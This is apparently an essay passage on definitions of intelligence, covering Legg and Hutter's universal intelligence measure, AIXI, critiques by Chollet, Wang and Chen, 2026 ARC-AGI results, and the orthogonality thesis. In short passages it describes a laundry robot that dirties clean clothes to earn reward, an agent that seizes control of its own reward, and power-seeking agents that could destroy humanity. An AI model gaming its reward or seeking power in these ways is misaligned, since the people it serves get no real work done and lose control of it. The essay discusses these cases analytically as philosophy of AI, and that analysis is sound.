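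According to mkschleg's summary in *John McCarthy's definition of intelligence*, Sutton proposed adding to McCarthy's definition that a goal-achieving system is one "more usefully understood in terms of outcomes than in terms of mechanisms". His example is a thermostat. Someone who lives in the house can usefully think of it as trying to keep the rooms at 20 degrees. She can then predict that the heating will come on if she opens a window in January, without knowing how the thermostat works. Knowing the goal doesn't help a repairer who finds the heating still running at 26 degrees, because he needs to know about the sensor and the switch. McCarthy would probably not have objected to Sutton's addition, since he had argued in the 1970s that even a thermostat can be said to have beliefs, such as that the room is too cold, where saying so helps people understand it.

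This makes goals relative to observers but not arbitrary. Nobody will predict the thermostat better by supposing it wants 30 degrees. Almost everyone who plays against a chess program does best to assume it is trying to win, since hardly anyone could follow its calculations. Oddly, an engineer who could follow them might have no use for the goal, so the program would have a goal relative to the player but not to the engineer. The same would be true of people if anyone could predict them neuron by neuron.

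Judging whether a system's goal is sane then becomes harder, because someone must first decide which goal it has. Suppose the pebble collector has a counter above the door of its store. Until the counter jams, the machine behaves the same way whether it wants pebbles or wants the counter to go up. One observer may think it has a harmless hobby and another that it is obsessed with the counter, and its behaviour before the jam may not show that either is wrong.

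Sutton's account already excludes some of the cases that the coherence test would catch. If the thermostat started heating the house in August and switched itself off in January, the resident would stop describing it by its goals and call the repairer, rather than conclude that it had acquired a mad goal. Observers look for a goal that makes sense of what a system does, and when its behaviour is chaotic enough they tend to conclude that it has broken down. This is close to Anscombe's doubt that the man with the saucer of mud really wants it. On Sutton's account, therefore, a goal can look mad only if the system pursues it steadily enough to be worth describing as having one.

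The pebble collector easily meets that condition, but observers who agree that it is after pebbles can still say that pebbles are not worth the trouble. How well a description predicts behaviour does not affect the content test. The reflection test is harder to apply, because it asks what an agent would think of its own goal, and Sutton's account does not require the agent to contain a goal that it could think about.

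*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* looks for goals inside the system instead. It counts a system as goal-directed if its internal workings can be separated into a fairly compact goal and a process that pursues it. The thermostat fits this description rather well, because turning its dial from 20 to 22 changes what the rest of the device pursues without changing how it works. It does much worse on a further condition, that the process can reach its goal in a broad range of environments. If the boiler breaks or someone leaves a door open, a thermostat can only keep the heating switched on. McCarthy's sentence doesn't require this breadth, which is the main thing Legg and Hutter added.

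### About seventy definitions

Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter wanted a definition of intelligence that would apply to any machine, and they began by collecting existing ones. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) lists 71, of which 18 come from dictionaries, encyclopedias and professional groups, 35 from psychologists and 18 from AI researchers. Legg and Hutter identify three recurring features: intelligence belongs to an individual agent interacting with an environment, it is related to the agent's success at some goal, and it depends on adapting to different goals and environments. They combine these into an informal definition, in which intelligence is an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

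The second feature is less common than this suggests. Ten of the AI researchers' definitions mention goals or ends, including Legg and Hutter's own. About five of the psychologists' definitions do, counting David Wechsler's phrase "act purposefully". None of the 18 definitions from dictionaries and groups does. They refer instead to learning, reasoning, understanding and adapting to new situations. *Universal Intelligence* argues that a definition can imply a goal without naming one. Many psychologists describe intelligence as success, or as profiting from experience, and nobody can succeed or profit without some objective. On this view, an agent needs abilities such as reasoning and learning to reach its objectives in unfamiliar surroundings.

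That is a reasonable reading of most of the list, though some of the definitions bear on which objectives count. The psychologist Cyril Burt would have excluded that question, since he calls intelligence "a quality that is intellectual and not emotional or moral". But Alfred Binet, who devised the first modern intelligence test, thought its core was judgement, or good sense. George Stoddard's definition includes the social value of what a person does, and Howard Gardner's requires problems or products that some culture values. Hideyuki Nakashima, an AI researcher, defines intelligence as processing information properly, and adds that the system acquires its criteria for what is proper as it goes along, rather than having them fixed beforehand. The common core that Legg and Hutter extracted leaves all of this out. They don't claim that the list compels anyone to accept their definition, and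 they accept that it is hard to call any one definition objectively correct.

### From the sentence to a formula

Turning the sentence into mathematics requires an agent, a set of environments and a way to tell the agent its goal. *Universal Intelligence* considers building the goal into the agent, but such an agent would have only one goal. Explaining the goal in words would work for people but not for dogs. The paper instead uses reward, as animal trainers do. A dog may always want more treats, but a trainer can get it to fetch, roll over or find a lost child by changing what earns one. Similarly, the formal agent always tries to maximise reward, and each environment determines what earns it.

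A program that issues observations and rewards in response to actions is therefore a complete test that includes the goal. In one example from the paper, the environment tosses two coins each round and the agent guesses how many heads will come up, keeping both coins if it is right. With fair coins, a guess of one head is right half the time, and a guess of either zero or two is right a quarter of the time. If the coins are biased, a good agent will notice after a while and change its guess.

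The next problem is how to add up rewards over time. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per round and sticks to it, while another explores for 80 rounds, averaging 0.2, and then earns 1 per round forever. The first agent leads by 90 to 36 after 100 rounds but trails by 900 to 936 after 1,000. Which agent is better depends on how much later rewards count. A discount factor settles that only by limiting how far ahead it is worth looking. At $\gamma = 0.95$ the limit is roughly 20 steps, and whatever the limit, some task will need more. Legg and Hutter wanted a single measure that did not require the user to set such a number.

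They require instead that the total reward from any environment can never exceed 1. An environment may pay up to ½ in the first round, ¼ in the second, ⅛ in the third and so on, in which case an agent that wastes three rounds has lost seven eighths of what was available. Another may hold back its whole payment until round 5,000. Each environment thus comes with its own degree of urgency, and no discount factor is needed. The cap also keeps the sum finite, and prevents one environment from swamping the rest by paying in millions. The value of an environment $\mu$ (mu) to an agent $\pi$ (pi) is its expected total reward there:

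$$V^{\pi}_{\mu} = \mathbf{E}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{\infty} r_i\right) \le 1$$

The set of environments, $E$, contains every environment of this kind that a computer could simulate. These can involve chance, because a program can specify the probabilities of a coin toss without predicting the result. The set is infinite, so equal positive weights would add up to infinity. The formula instead gives simpler environments more weight. The complexity of an environment, $K(\mu)$, is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, since a few lines of code can print it, whereas a trillion random digits usually have no description much shorter than themselves. Each additional bit halves the weight, so an environment's weight is $2^{-K(\mu)}$.

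Simple environments are given more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Given the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, nearly everyone says that 10 comes next. But the formula $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for the first four terms, and then 58. Intelligence tests mark 10 as correct because it follows from the simpler rule. Weighting environments by simplicity also favours agents that expect simple patterns, on average, because they will be right in the environments that count most. Such an agent may still lose in a particular case. In an example from the paper, a man offers you ten-dollar notes one at a time, and saying "Yes" has won the note every time so far, but he will shoot you if you say "Yes" to the thirteenth. Saying "Yes" again is the intelligent choice on the evidence, though a less intelligent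 person who had not noticed the pattern might survive.

Complexity here is different from difficulty. An environment with thousands of intricate rules could give the full reward whatever the agent did. It would be very easy, but its weight would still be low, because the weight depends only on the length of the environment's description.

Universal intelligence, written $\Upsilon$ (upsilon), is the sum over all these environments of weight times expected reward:

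$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

### Three environments

A toy case shows how strongly the weights favour simple environments. Suppose there are only three environments, with complexities of 2, 4 and 6 bits, though real ones would need far longer programs. Agent A is excellent in the simplest environment and nearly useless in the other two, while Agent B is mediocre in the simplest and excellent in the others.

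| Environment | Complexity $K$ | Weight $2^{-K}$ | A's expected reward | B's expected reward | A's contribution | B's contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.2500 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2250 | 0.1250 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.0625 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.0063 | 0.0563 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.0156 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.0016 | 0.0141 |
| Total | | | | | about 0.233 | about 0.195 |

A scores higher, although B's unweighted average reward is much higher, at 0.77 against 0.37. Even if B earned the full reward in both of the more complex environments, it would score only about 0.203. To match A with its other results unchanged, B would have to raise its reward in the simplest environment from 0.5 to 0.65.

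B scores lower despite doing well in more environments because one simple environment can dominate a sum of only three. The full sum does favour general ability, since it contains a great many fairly simple environments and an agent that is good at only a few of them will score low. The paper's example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Chess is a single environment with a long description, and Deep Blue can do nothing else, so its score is very low. It scores below a crude learner that keeps a table of which action has brought the most reward after each observation and tries a random action a tenth of the time.

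Legg and Hutter build better agents by adding to that learner. Remembering the last two steps lets it discover that some environments reward alternating between two actions. Looking two steps ahead helps in a game with a playground slide. Resting at the bottom for the first two rounds earns 1/32 and then 1/64, or 3/64 altogether. Climbing earns nothing in the first round, but sliding down in the second gives 1/4, more than five times as much. An agent that considers only the next reward climbs only by accident. The formula ranks such agents in the order most people would expect, which Legg and Hutter take as evidence for it.

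No program can compute the score exactly, because none can work out $K$ for every environment. One can only approximate it, for instance by testing an agent on a sample of randomly generated environments. The weights also depend to some extent on the programming language used to measure $K$, which became one of the main objections to the formula.

### AIXI

The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, which Hutter had defined some years earlier. AIXI starts by treating every computable environment as possible and gives each one its weight $2^{-K}$. It then discards the environments that its observations rule out and adjusts the odds of the rest. Before each action, it considers every way the future could go in each remaining environment and picks the action with the greatest expected total reward.

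In the toy case, the weights are in the ratio 16 to 4 to 1, so AIXI would initially assign a probability of 76 per cent to the simplest environment, 19 per cent to the next and 5 per cent to the most complex. If the first observation ruled out the simplest environment, the probabilities of the other two would become 80 and 20 per cent, provided both made that observation equally likely. AIXI might still use a round on an action that brought no reward, if the result would show which of the two environments it was in and so help it get more reward later.

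Nobody can build AIXI, because it would need to know $K$ and would then have to consider an infinite number of possible worlds. Legg and Hutter derived their measure from an earlier ordering of agents that Hutter had designed around AIXI, so AIXI ranks highest by construction, and its rank is not independent evidence that the formula captures intelligence. AIXI is an exact description of perfect performance by this standard, which makes it easy to see what the standard leaves out. AIXI assigns a probability to every world a computer could simulate, but it does not assess whether the reward is worth having.

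### Where the goals come from

Goals appear in the formula only inside $V$, as rewards that the environment supplies. In the reward hypothesis, as Sutton put it in his 2023 lecture, the reward also comes from outside the agent. Suppose two environments are alike except that one rewards each pebble added to a heap and the other rewards each patient cured. If the two reward rules are equally long to write down, the environments have about the same weight, and an agent gains as much by excelling at the first as at the second. An agent that understood the pebble environment perfectly, but thought the heap pointless and did something better instead, would score nothing there, the same as an agent not intelligent enough to find any pebbles.

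If the rules differ in length, the shorter one gets more weight. "One point per pebble" is much easier to specify than "one point for each person who is better off", because the second requires a definition of "better off". If that definition added ten bits, the pebble environment would weigh 1,024 times as much. The formula therefore weights goals unequally, but only by the length of their descriptions, which doesn't indicate whether they are worth pursuing.

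Legg and Hutter keep the reward outside the agent. They acknowledge that this is unrealistic for people, whose pain at touching something hot arises inside them, and that a more accurate model would have a separate goal system that interpreted the state of the world and rewarded the agent accordingly. For simplicity, they treat that system as part of the environment. They rule out giving the agent complete control of its rewards, because the perfect agent would then award itself the maximum for ever and do nothing else, which they compare to taking drugs. That would make the score meaningless. But a person who gives up a foolish ambition after careful thought has also changed what counts as success for her, and a framework that fixes the reward from outside leaves out her decision too.

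## Objections to the goal-achievement definition, 2007–2026

Legg and Hutter accept that it is hard to call any definition of intelligence objectively correct, so it isn't obvious what a critic could show. The usual answer comes from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who had the same difficulty in 1950 when trying to define probability. Scientists often replace a loose everyday concept with a stricter one, and Carnap thought it made little sense to ask whether the replacement was right. He thought we could ask only how satisfactory it is and whether another would be better.

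Carnap used four criteria: similarity to ordinary use, exactness, fruitfulness (how many general laws the new concept helps to state) and simplicity. These can conflict. "Fish" once covered more or less everything that swims in the sea. When zoologists excluded whales and seals, they moved the word further from ordinary use, but they could then say much more that was true of all fish.

In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, Pei Wang (2019) applies four criteria to definitions of intelligence: similarity, exactness, fruitfulness and simplicity. To meet the similarity criterion, a definition must fit an average person, leave room for clever animals and machines, and exclude a program that only sorts a list. An exact definition can't explain intelligence by "mind" or "thinking", which are no clearer. Engineers can use a fruitful definition to decide which features of the human mind to reproduce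 and which to ignore. Researchers weigh the criteria differently, so they can agree on all four and still prefer different definitions. Wang admires Legg and Hutter's definition for its exactness and simplicity, but finds it weaker on similarity and fruitfulness.

### Chen's verdict on reward

Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, uses the same criteria to compare six definitions, looking for one that could rank people and machines on a single scale. The reward-maximisation definition is among the simplest. It is less exact, because a program's reward is one number while people have several needs that cannot replace one another, as food cannot make up for lost sleep. Its fruitfulness is mixed. It has served reinforcement learning well and makes it easy to compare two programs, or two stock traders, but a person is harder to compare with a program. She may care more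 about enjoying a puzzle game than about the score, and nobody can inspect her inner rewards as an engineer can inspect a program's.

Chen also finds the definition unlike the ordinary concept, though his arguments are uneven. In a well-known experiment, children could have more marshmallows if they put off eating the first. Chen says a reward definition would favour the child who eats it immediately, but that is true only if the definition counts just the next reward, and the usual version counts the whole return. He replies that totals can't distinguish a child who planned to wait from one who waited by mistake. This is fair for a single trial, but Legg and Hutter's formula averages over many environments, where such luck should even out.

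Chen gives the example of a laundry robot that earns reward for washing dirty clothes, so it dirties clean ones to wash them again. He says that ignoring everything except the reward is not what people mean by intelligence.

He proposes instead that intelligence is the ability to make accurate predictions and gain something by acting on them. Requiring a gain excludes weather-forecasting systems, which predict but gain nothing. It also distinguishes between two people who both foresee a good olive harvest, when one only uses less oil until prices fall and the other reserves the oil presses and makes a fortune renting them out. What counts as a gain depends on what the agent values, so someone who makes sacrifices for his family can still be acting intelligently. But the definition then fails to exclude the laundry robot, which correctly predicts that muddy shirts will need washing and gets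 exactly what it values.

### The choice of reference machine

Legg and Hutter weight each environment by the length of the shortest program that describes it, and that length depends on the programming language. In a language with a one-word command for chess, chess would be among the simplest environments. Theorists call the computer that runs the chosen language the reference machine.

For many purposes the choice of language hardly matters, because a translator from one language to another has a fixed length, and switching languages changes the length of any description by at most that much. In the formula, however, each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so even a short translator can change the weights a great deal. Suppose a new language reverses the complexities of the three environments in the earlier example. Agent A still earns 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1, and Agent B still earns 0.5,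 0.9 and 0.9.

| Environment | Old complexity | New complexity | New weight | A's contribution | B's contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 6 | 0.0156 | 0.0141 | 0.0078 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 0.0625 | 0.0063 | 0.0563 |
| 3 | 6 | 2 | 0.2500 | 0.0250 | 0.2250 |
| Total | | | | about 0.045 | about 0.289 |

In the old language A won by 0.233 to 0.195. Now B wins by more than six to one, although neither agent has changed.

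Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that such reversals can be made almost arbitrarily extreme. Hutter was partly criticising his own work, since he had invented AIXI, the agent that ranks highest on the formula. One proof starts with any policy a computer could follow, however foolish. It then constructs a reference machine that gives most of the weight to an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy, but gives no reward for ever after the first departure. An AIXI that uses this machine will follow the policy unless it expects almost no reward from doing so. It never gets evidence that departing would be safe, because while it follows the policy it sees exactly what it would see in an environment without the penalty. For example, if the task is to predict a string of zeros and ones and the policy gets only every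 third digit right, AIXI will keep being right a third of the time, whereas tossing a coin would be right half the time.

When scored using an ordinary machine, an AIXI with this fear gets close to the lowest possible mark. An unmodified AIXI can also score badly if the measure is changed. Suppose nearly all the weight is on an environment that gives no reward forever if the agent starts with AIXI's first action, and full reward forever if it starts with any other. AIXI then scores almost 0, and an agent that starts differently scores almost 1. Any policy that a computer could follow, including doing nothing, scores very close to the top on some machine. Deep Blue, which ranked below a crude learner in Legg and Hutter's comparison, could therefore rank near the top on another machine. Leike and Hutter conclude that the score is subjective and that AIXI is only a relative theory of intelligence.

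A defender can reply that nobody would choose these machines. *Universal Intelligence* had already noted that changing the machine could change the ranking. It suggested allowing only simple machines, and predicted that the choice would matter little for highly intelligent agents. Leike and Hutter call the machines in their proofs unnatural, but nobody has been able to say what a natural one is. One proposal is to require a short translator between the chosen machine and some agreed one. This may not exclude much, because programs for the ordinary machine need at most ten extra bits to run on one rigged so that the frightened AIXI disobeys only when it expects obedience to earn less than a thousandth of the possible reward. The proposal also only moves the arbitrary choice to the agreed machine, as Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), points out.

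In practice, someone comparing real systems would pick an ordinary programming language, and large differences in ability would probably appear whichever one they picked, though small ones might not. The theorems weaken the claim that the formula is objective much more than they weaken the informal definition, which doesn't mention a machine.

### Ten billion dollars

*Playing Taboo with “Intelligence”*, a chapter of an online book about advanced AI, argues that a definition of intelligence should divide an agent's power to achieve its goals by the resources it uses. Its example is a person who receives ten billion dollars from Bill Gates. She can now achieve many more goals in many more places, but hardly anyone would say that she had become more intelligent. The chapter therefore defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization".

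As it stands, the example is not a problem for Legg and Hutter's formula. Their agent is only the part that makes decisions, so a bank balance belongs to the environment, and the formula compares agents in the same environments. McCarthy's "computational part" also excludes the money. The example becomes a problem if she spends the money on computers and builds a program that wins by checking a trillion times as many possibilities as its rivals, because that computing power is inside the agent.

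*Universal Intelligence* replies that adding a limit on resources to the definition is "either superfluous, or wrong". If every real agent has limited resources, the definition needn't mention the limit. If someone discovered a vastly more powerful kind of computer, it would be odd to say that the resulting machines weren't intelligent just because they computed so much. People also don't normally judge intelligence relative to the resources used. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call it more intelligent than a person because its brain was smaller. Legg and Hutter think efficiency is important to engineers but is a different property from intelligence.

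Wang disagrees about how people ordinarily use the word "intelligence". He says every intelligence test he knows of has a stated or implied time limit, and that people don't usually consider it intelligent to go through every possibility and pick the best, which is roughly what AIXI does.

Both sides have a point, but dividing the score by the resources used can't be the right amendment. An agent that scored 0.001 with a millionth of the resources would beat one that scored 0.9 by a factor of more than 1,000, so a simple gadget could outrank a person. Comparing agents that have the same time and computing power would be more sensible. This keeps the original definition and adds a condition to the test. It also gives the right answer about the rat, which would equal a person if it did as well in the same time.

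### Skill that money can buy

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argues that achieving goals is the wrong thing to measure, even when systems use the same resources. A person who plays excellent chess must be intelligent, because she had to learn the game with abilities that she could have used to learn something else. Excellent play doesn't show that a chess program is intelligent. Chollet attributes the intelligence to its developers, who can give the program as much skill as they like by building in knowledge of the game or supplying unlimited practice. The program may still be useless at everything else.

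He therefore defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. If two systems start with similar knowledge and get similar practice on tasks that neither could have prepared for, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent. The measure also takes into account how far the test differs from the practice. Chollet calls this generalisation difficulty, and defines it with the same notion of shortest programs that Legg and Hutter use:

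$$GD = \frac{H(\text{test solution} \mid \text{practice solution})}{H(\text{test solution})}$$

The difficulty is a fraction. Its denominator is the length of the shortest program that does well enough on the test. Its numerator is the length of the shortest program that could turn the simplest perfect solution to the practice tasks into one that does well enough on the test. Suppose the test solution is 200 bits long. If the practice solution already works on the test, almost nothing needs adding and the difficulty is close to 0, as when a pupil's exam repeats the sums they practised. If turning the practice solution into the test solution takes 150 bits, the difficulty is 0.75.

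Chollet also rejects a universal scale of intelligence. People are good at finding a short route through a few points on a map, but when asked for the longest route they do worse than a simple rule of thumb. He concludes that human intelligence, like the human body, is adaptable but specialised, and that test designers have to specify which range of tasks a test covers. For AI, he recommends the range that matters to people.

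Legg and Hutter can answer that their formula already favours fast learners, since an agent that takes too long to understand an environment misses the early rewards. They can add that nobody could prepare a program separately for infinitely many environments. But Leike and Hutter show that if later rewards count for less, a program could come close to the top score by memorising what AIXI would do for a limited number of initial steps. At a discount factor of 0.95, the first 100 steps account for more than 99 per cent of the possible return. Nobody could compile so large a table of answers, but it would contain a great deal of built-in skill and no ability to learn. Legg and Hutter accept this sort of consequence in *Universal Intelligence*. They would call a gigantic look-up table intelligent if it could succeed in a huge range of environments, regardless of how it worked.

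Chollet disagrees with Legg and Hutter about what the word "intelligence" is for. Their definition suits someone who wants to know what a machine can do, perhaps because she is worried about it, while Chollet's measure is better for finding out how the machine will cope with a task its makers never thought of.

Chollet's definition has also drawn objections. Chen observes that children learn many things more easily than adults, so defining intelligence as learning efficiency would imply that people become less intelligent as they grow up. Correcting for prior knowledge makes this problem worse, because adults start with more of it. Chen is wrong to say that Chollet assumes unlimited data, since Chollet's central argument is that a test must control for the amount of data. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue, makes a milder objection. It treats efficient learning as one manifestation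 of intelligence and expresses doubt that the whole "sprawling intuitive notion" can be reduced to it.

### ARC-AGI in late 2026

Chollet published a test alongside his definition, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now known as ARC-AGI. Each puzzle in the first two versions shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the test-taker has to work out the rule behind it and apply it to a new grid. The original test was designed to require only knowledge that Chollet thinks people are born with, such as how to count small numbers, that objects hold together, and that some things pursue goals. ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, consists of small interactive games. The player gets no instructions and has to discover how to play and what counts as winning.

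Machines had gone a long way towards solving these tests by December 2026. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams in the annual contest scored above 85 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, and that the best reached 91.25 per cent, compared with 24.03 per cent for the previous year's winner. The winner of the ARC-AGI-3 contest scored 72.56 per cent. OpenAI's commercial model GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 in September, as the contest's organisers reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 100 per cent.

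That perfect score came from a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. The same model scored 70.3 per cent on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize results that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in November. Memory seems to explain much of the effect of such setups. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tripled its score once it could keep its previous reasoning and condense a long history. The adapted setup may well be the fairer one, since a person who forgot her reasoning after every move would also do badly, but it measures the model and its memory together.

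It is less clear how intelligent these systems are by Chollet's own definition. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 75.56 per cent on the public ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard. Its agents try a few actions at a time to test guesses about a game's rules, then record which guesses they have confirmed or ruled out. The underlying model does not change during the test games, so all the learning happens in these notes and in the model's context. This looks very much like acquiring a new skill from little experience. It is also hard to reconcile with Chen's view that the AI agents now common in business don't count as intelligent, partly because they only react and cannot predict unprompted.

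But Chollet's measure corrects for prior knowledge as well as practice, and the entry's language model, with 176 billion parameters, had already learned from vast amounts of text. His 2019 paper said that nobody should use such a test on systems with more built-in knowledge than it assumes. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* plots scores against efficiency, measured as cost per task, which leaves out what the system knew beforehand. The results therefore show that machines can quickly learn games that are new to them, which many people doubted in 2019, but not how much of that ability came from earlier training.

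### Adapting without enough knowledge or time

Wang's definition goes further than Chollet's. He defines intelligence as a system's ability to adapt with too little knowledge, time and computing power to solve its problems perfectly. The system must be finite, work in real time, and be open to tasks that nobody prepared it for. Working in real time means that new tasks can arrive at any moment and late answers lose value. On Wang's view, a visitor with no map, a dying phone and 20 minutes to catch a train needs some intelligence to find the way, whereas a satnav with a complete map needs none, because it computes the best route by a fixed procedure.

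In Wang's definition, a system adapts if it adjusts its behaviour reasonably in light of its past experience, even if the future turns out differently and the adjustment makes things worse. The opposite of intelligence is therefore a fixed ability, such as an animal's instinct or a calculator's arithmetic, which may work perfectly.

AIXI is about as far from this as possible, since it has unlimited computing power. Wang also objects that in Legg and Hutter's framework, an agent's actions can change its rewards but not its environment. This objection seems mistaken. In their example of the playground slide, climbing puts the agent at the top, and what happens next depends on its being there. The agent can't change the underlying rules of its world, but neither can people.

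Chen objects that defining intelligence by adaptation is too broad, since it would include viruses, which can infect several species, and tardigrades, tiny animals that survive freezing. Wang answers this well by counting only changes that an individual makes during its lifetime as a result of its own experience, which excludes evolved traits. A machine with enough knowledge and computing power to solve every problem instantly is a harder case. Legg and Hutter would give it the highest score, while Wang would have to say that it did not need intelligence. He might not mind, since he thinks such a machine is impossible and wants a definition that guides the building of real ones. His own reasoning system, NARS, follows directly from that definition.

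In a survey of AI researchers and engineers that Chen cites, 56 per cent agreed with the definition, more than agreed with any of the eight others. Wang thinks Legg and Hutter are studying a different problem under the same name, but he doesn't say that they are wrong.

### The bored child

If intelligence is measured by goals achieved, and the goal is a good mark, then a clever child who leaves half of an intelligence test blank because she finds it dull counts as less intelligent than a plodding classmate who tries his best. Her teacher would not conclude that she is less able.

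Legg and Hutter avoid the problem by stipulating that their formal agent always wants reward, so differences in score reflect ability rather than motivation. This is reasonable for a program designed to maximise reward, but less helpful for people and for any machine that has acquired other interests. The formula scores what an agent does, so an agent that is unwilling to collect the reward gets the same score as one that is unable to.

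The natural amendment is to measure what an agent could achieve if it tried. That is closer to what people mean by ability but harder to test, since an examiner testing a child, for example, has to know whether she is trying. The examiner may also have to look at how she thinks, such as her memory or how readily she sees patterns, as well as at her results.

Psychologists treat it as an open question how far intelligence helps people get what they want. Measuring only results also settles part of that question in advance, because it makes more intelligent people more successful on average by definition. Suppose a gang will trust its money only to someone too dim to steal it. A dim man gets the well-paid job, and a cleverer man who can't hide his cleverness is turned away. The formula gives the dim man the higher score in that environment. Legg and Hutter could fairly answer that this is one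 environment among many, and that the cleverer man will make up for it in the others.

### Amendments and replacements

One can answer the objections about the reference machine, resources and boredom by amending the goal-achievement definition to name a machine, compare agents with equal computing power, and ask what each could do if it tried. Intelligence would still be the ability to achieve goals. Chollet and Wang reject the definition because they think intelligence lies in how a system learns or adapts, and that success is at most a sign of it.

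None of the five objections concerns the quality of the goals. Chollet assumes that his systems aim at high scores, and says that he does not try to model why they should. His measure gives some tasks more value than others, but whoever sets the test chooses those values. Wang's NARS can revise its goals in response to experience, but his definition gives no standard for judging whether a revised goal is better than the old one. The pebble collector could therefore satisfy every critic by being eager, sparing with its computing power, quick to learn the tides of an unfamiliar coast, and good at improvising when the quarry floods. The complaint that an intelligent agent would have noticed that pebbles aren't worth collecting is a separate objection.

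## Whether an intelligent agent could have any final goal, 2012–2026

People who make this complaint usually think that a really intelligent agent would give up a goal like collecting pebbles. In 2012 Nick Bostrom argued that it would not have to, a claim he called the orthogonality thesis. He pictures a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other, where almost every point stands for a possible agent. Some of these agents are brilliant and want only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or to make as many paperclips as possible.

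Bostrom's thesis is that "more or less" any level of intelligence could "in principle" go with almost any final goal. "More or less" allows for a few exceptions, such as a very dim system that might not have enough memory for a complicated set of goals, or a clever mind with an urgent desire to be stupid, which might not stay clever for long. "In principle" is the larger concession, because the thesis is about which agents are logically possible. Bostrom adds in a footnote that the thesis does not imply that it would be easy to give a superintelligence (a machine far cleverer than people) whatever goal one likes. He thinks some goals are easier to build in than others, since a machine that counts grains of sand would be simpler to make than one with human values.

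### Skill at means

Bostrom's thesis depends on his definition of intelligence, which is roughly "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". He does not need to decide whether Parfit is right that indifference to pain on future Tuesdays is irrational, because a man with that attitude could still be excellent at scheduling his operations. Bostrom treats morality the same way. Even if there are objective moral facts, and anyone who fully understands them is bound to act on them, an agent might plan excellently while lacking the faculty needed to fully understand them.

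The thesis also does not depend on Hume's view that beliefs alone cannot motivate anyone. Even if some beliefs can, an agent might have a desire strong enough to outweigh them, or it might be extremely intelligent and never acquire those beliefs.

With intelligence defined this way, the thesis can look true by definition, because skill at finding means will serve any end. But a real planner has to learn about the world, and perhaps it could not learn to understand people well without coming to care about some of the things they care about. To get permission for its quarry, the pebble collector must predict its neighbours' objections, including those about fairness. Most of the later dispute is about whether it could predict all these objections correctly and still not care about them.

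The thesis is also a premise in a well-known argument that AI could destroy humanity. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) presents it alongside the claim that agents would seek power as a means to most final goals. The paper states the thesis cautiously, as the claim that training a very capable system does not guarantee it will have any particular final goal, such as human welfare.

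### Armstrong's argument

Bostrom argued for the thesis only briefly. Stuart Armstrong, his colleague at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, defended it at greater length in *General Purpose Intelligence*. Armstrong first concedes that the thesis is false if taken literally. He sets aside goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, and goals so complicated that the agent would need, say, twenty years to check what its goal was. He then argues that highly intelligent agents could have more or less any other goal.

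Armstrong's first argument uses AIXI, a perfect reward-maximiser that nobody can build. AIXI will pursue any goal that someone can measure and turn into a reward. He imagines asking it to design a machine that could exist in our world and would pursue the same goal. Anyone who thinks that no such machine could exist must say that AIXI would fail, and so would a human society with huge resources and a million years to work on it. Armstrong finds this extraordinarily hard to believe.

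The argument puts the burden on the critic, but it will not convince someone who thinks real intelligence includes judging goals. By definition, AIXI takes its reward as given, and a critic could say this is why AIXI would have to build something less than fully intelligent.

Armstrong's second argument starts with human goals, which already range from those of saints to those of serial killers. Threatening someone with a gun can make them work hard at almost anything else. If a gunman forces an accountant to count sand, she will do it as intelligently as she does her other work. Armstrong suggests combining the gunman and the accountant in one program. The gunman's part need not be clever, since it only has to measure progress and punish failure. The resulting machine would work intelligently towards an arbitrary goal, although one could object that the part doing the thinking still wants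 only to avoid punishment.

His third argument avoids both difficulties. Suppose someone builds an oracle, a superintelligent machine that only answers questions about what would happen if someone took a given action, and connects it to a machine of ordinary human ability whose goal is to collect pebbles. The second machine asks which of its options would yield the most pebbles, takes that option, and asks again. Together they make a superintelligent pebble collector. Anyone who denies that this is possible has to say that only agents with certain goals can predict the world that well. A critic might reply that a wise oracle would refuse to help, but the oracle would then need some goal besides answering questions, and it isn't clear why predicting accurately should give it one.

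Armstrong thinks his arguments work best against convergence, the idea that all superintelligences designed by people would end up with one of a few goals. He argues that designers who wanted other goals would do everything they could to prevent this convergence. He quotes an online commentator who wondered how good a chess computer would have to become before it started feeding the hungry. He is less confident in ruling out the weaker idea that some large categories of goals are unreachable.

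None of this shows how common mad goals would be among the machines that people build. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that readers often move from "any combination is possible" to "intelligence tells you nothing about goals". In a small poll for the post, 14 of 16 people chose the answer that the thesis implies no relationship, or only an extremely weak one. With different wording, 10 of 13 chose answers about possibility alone. The name probably adds to the confusion, since many people take "orthogonal" to mean "uncorrelated".

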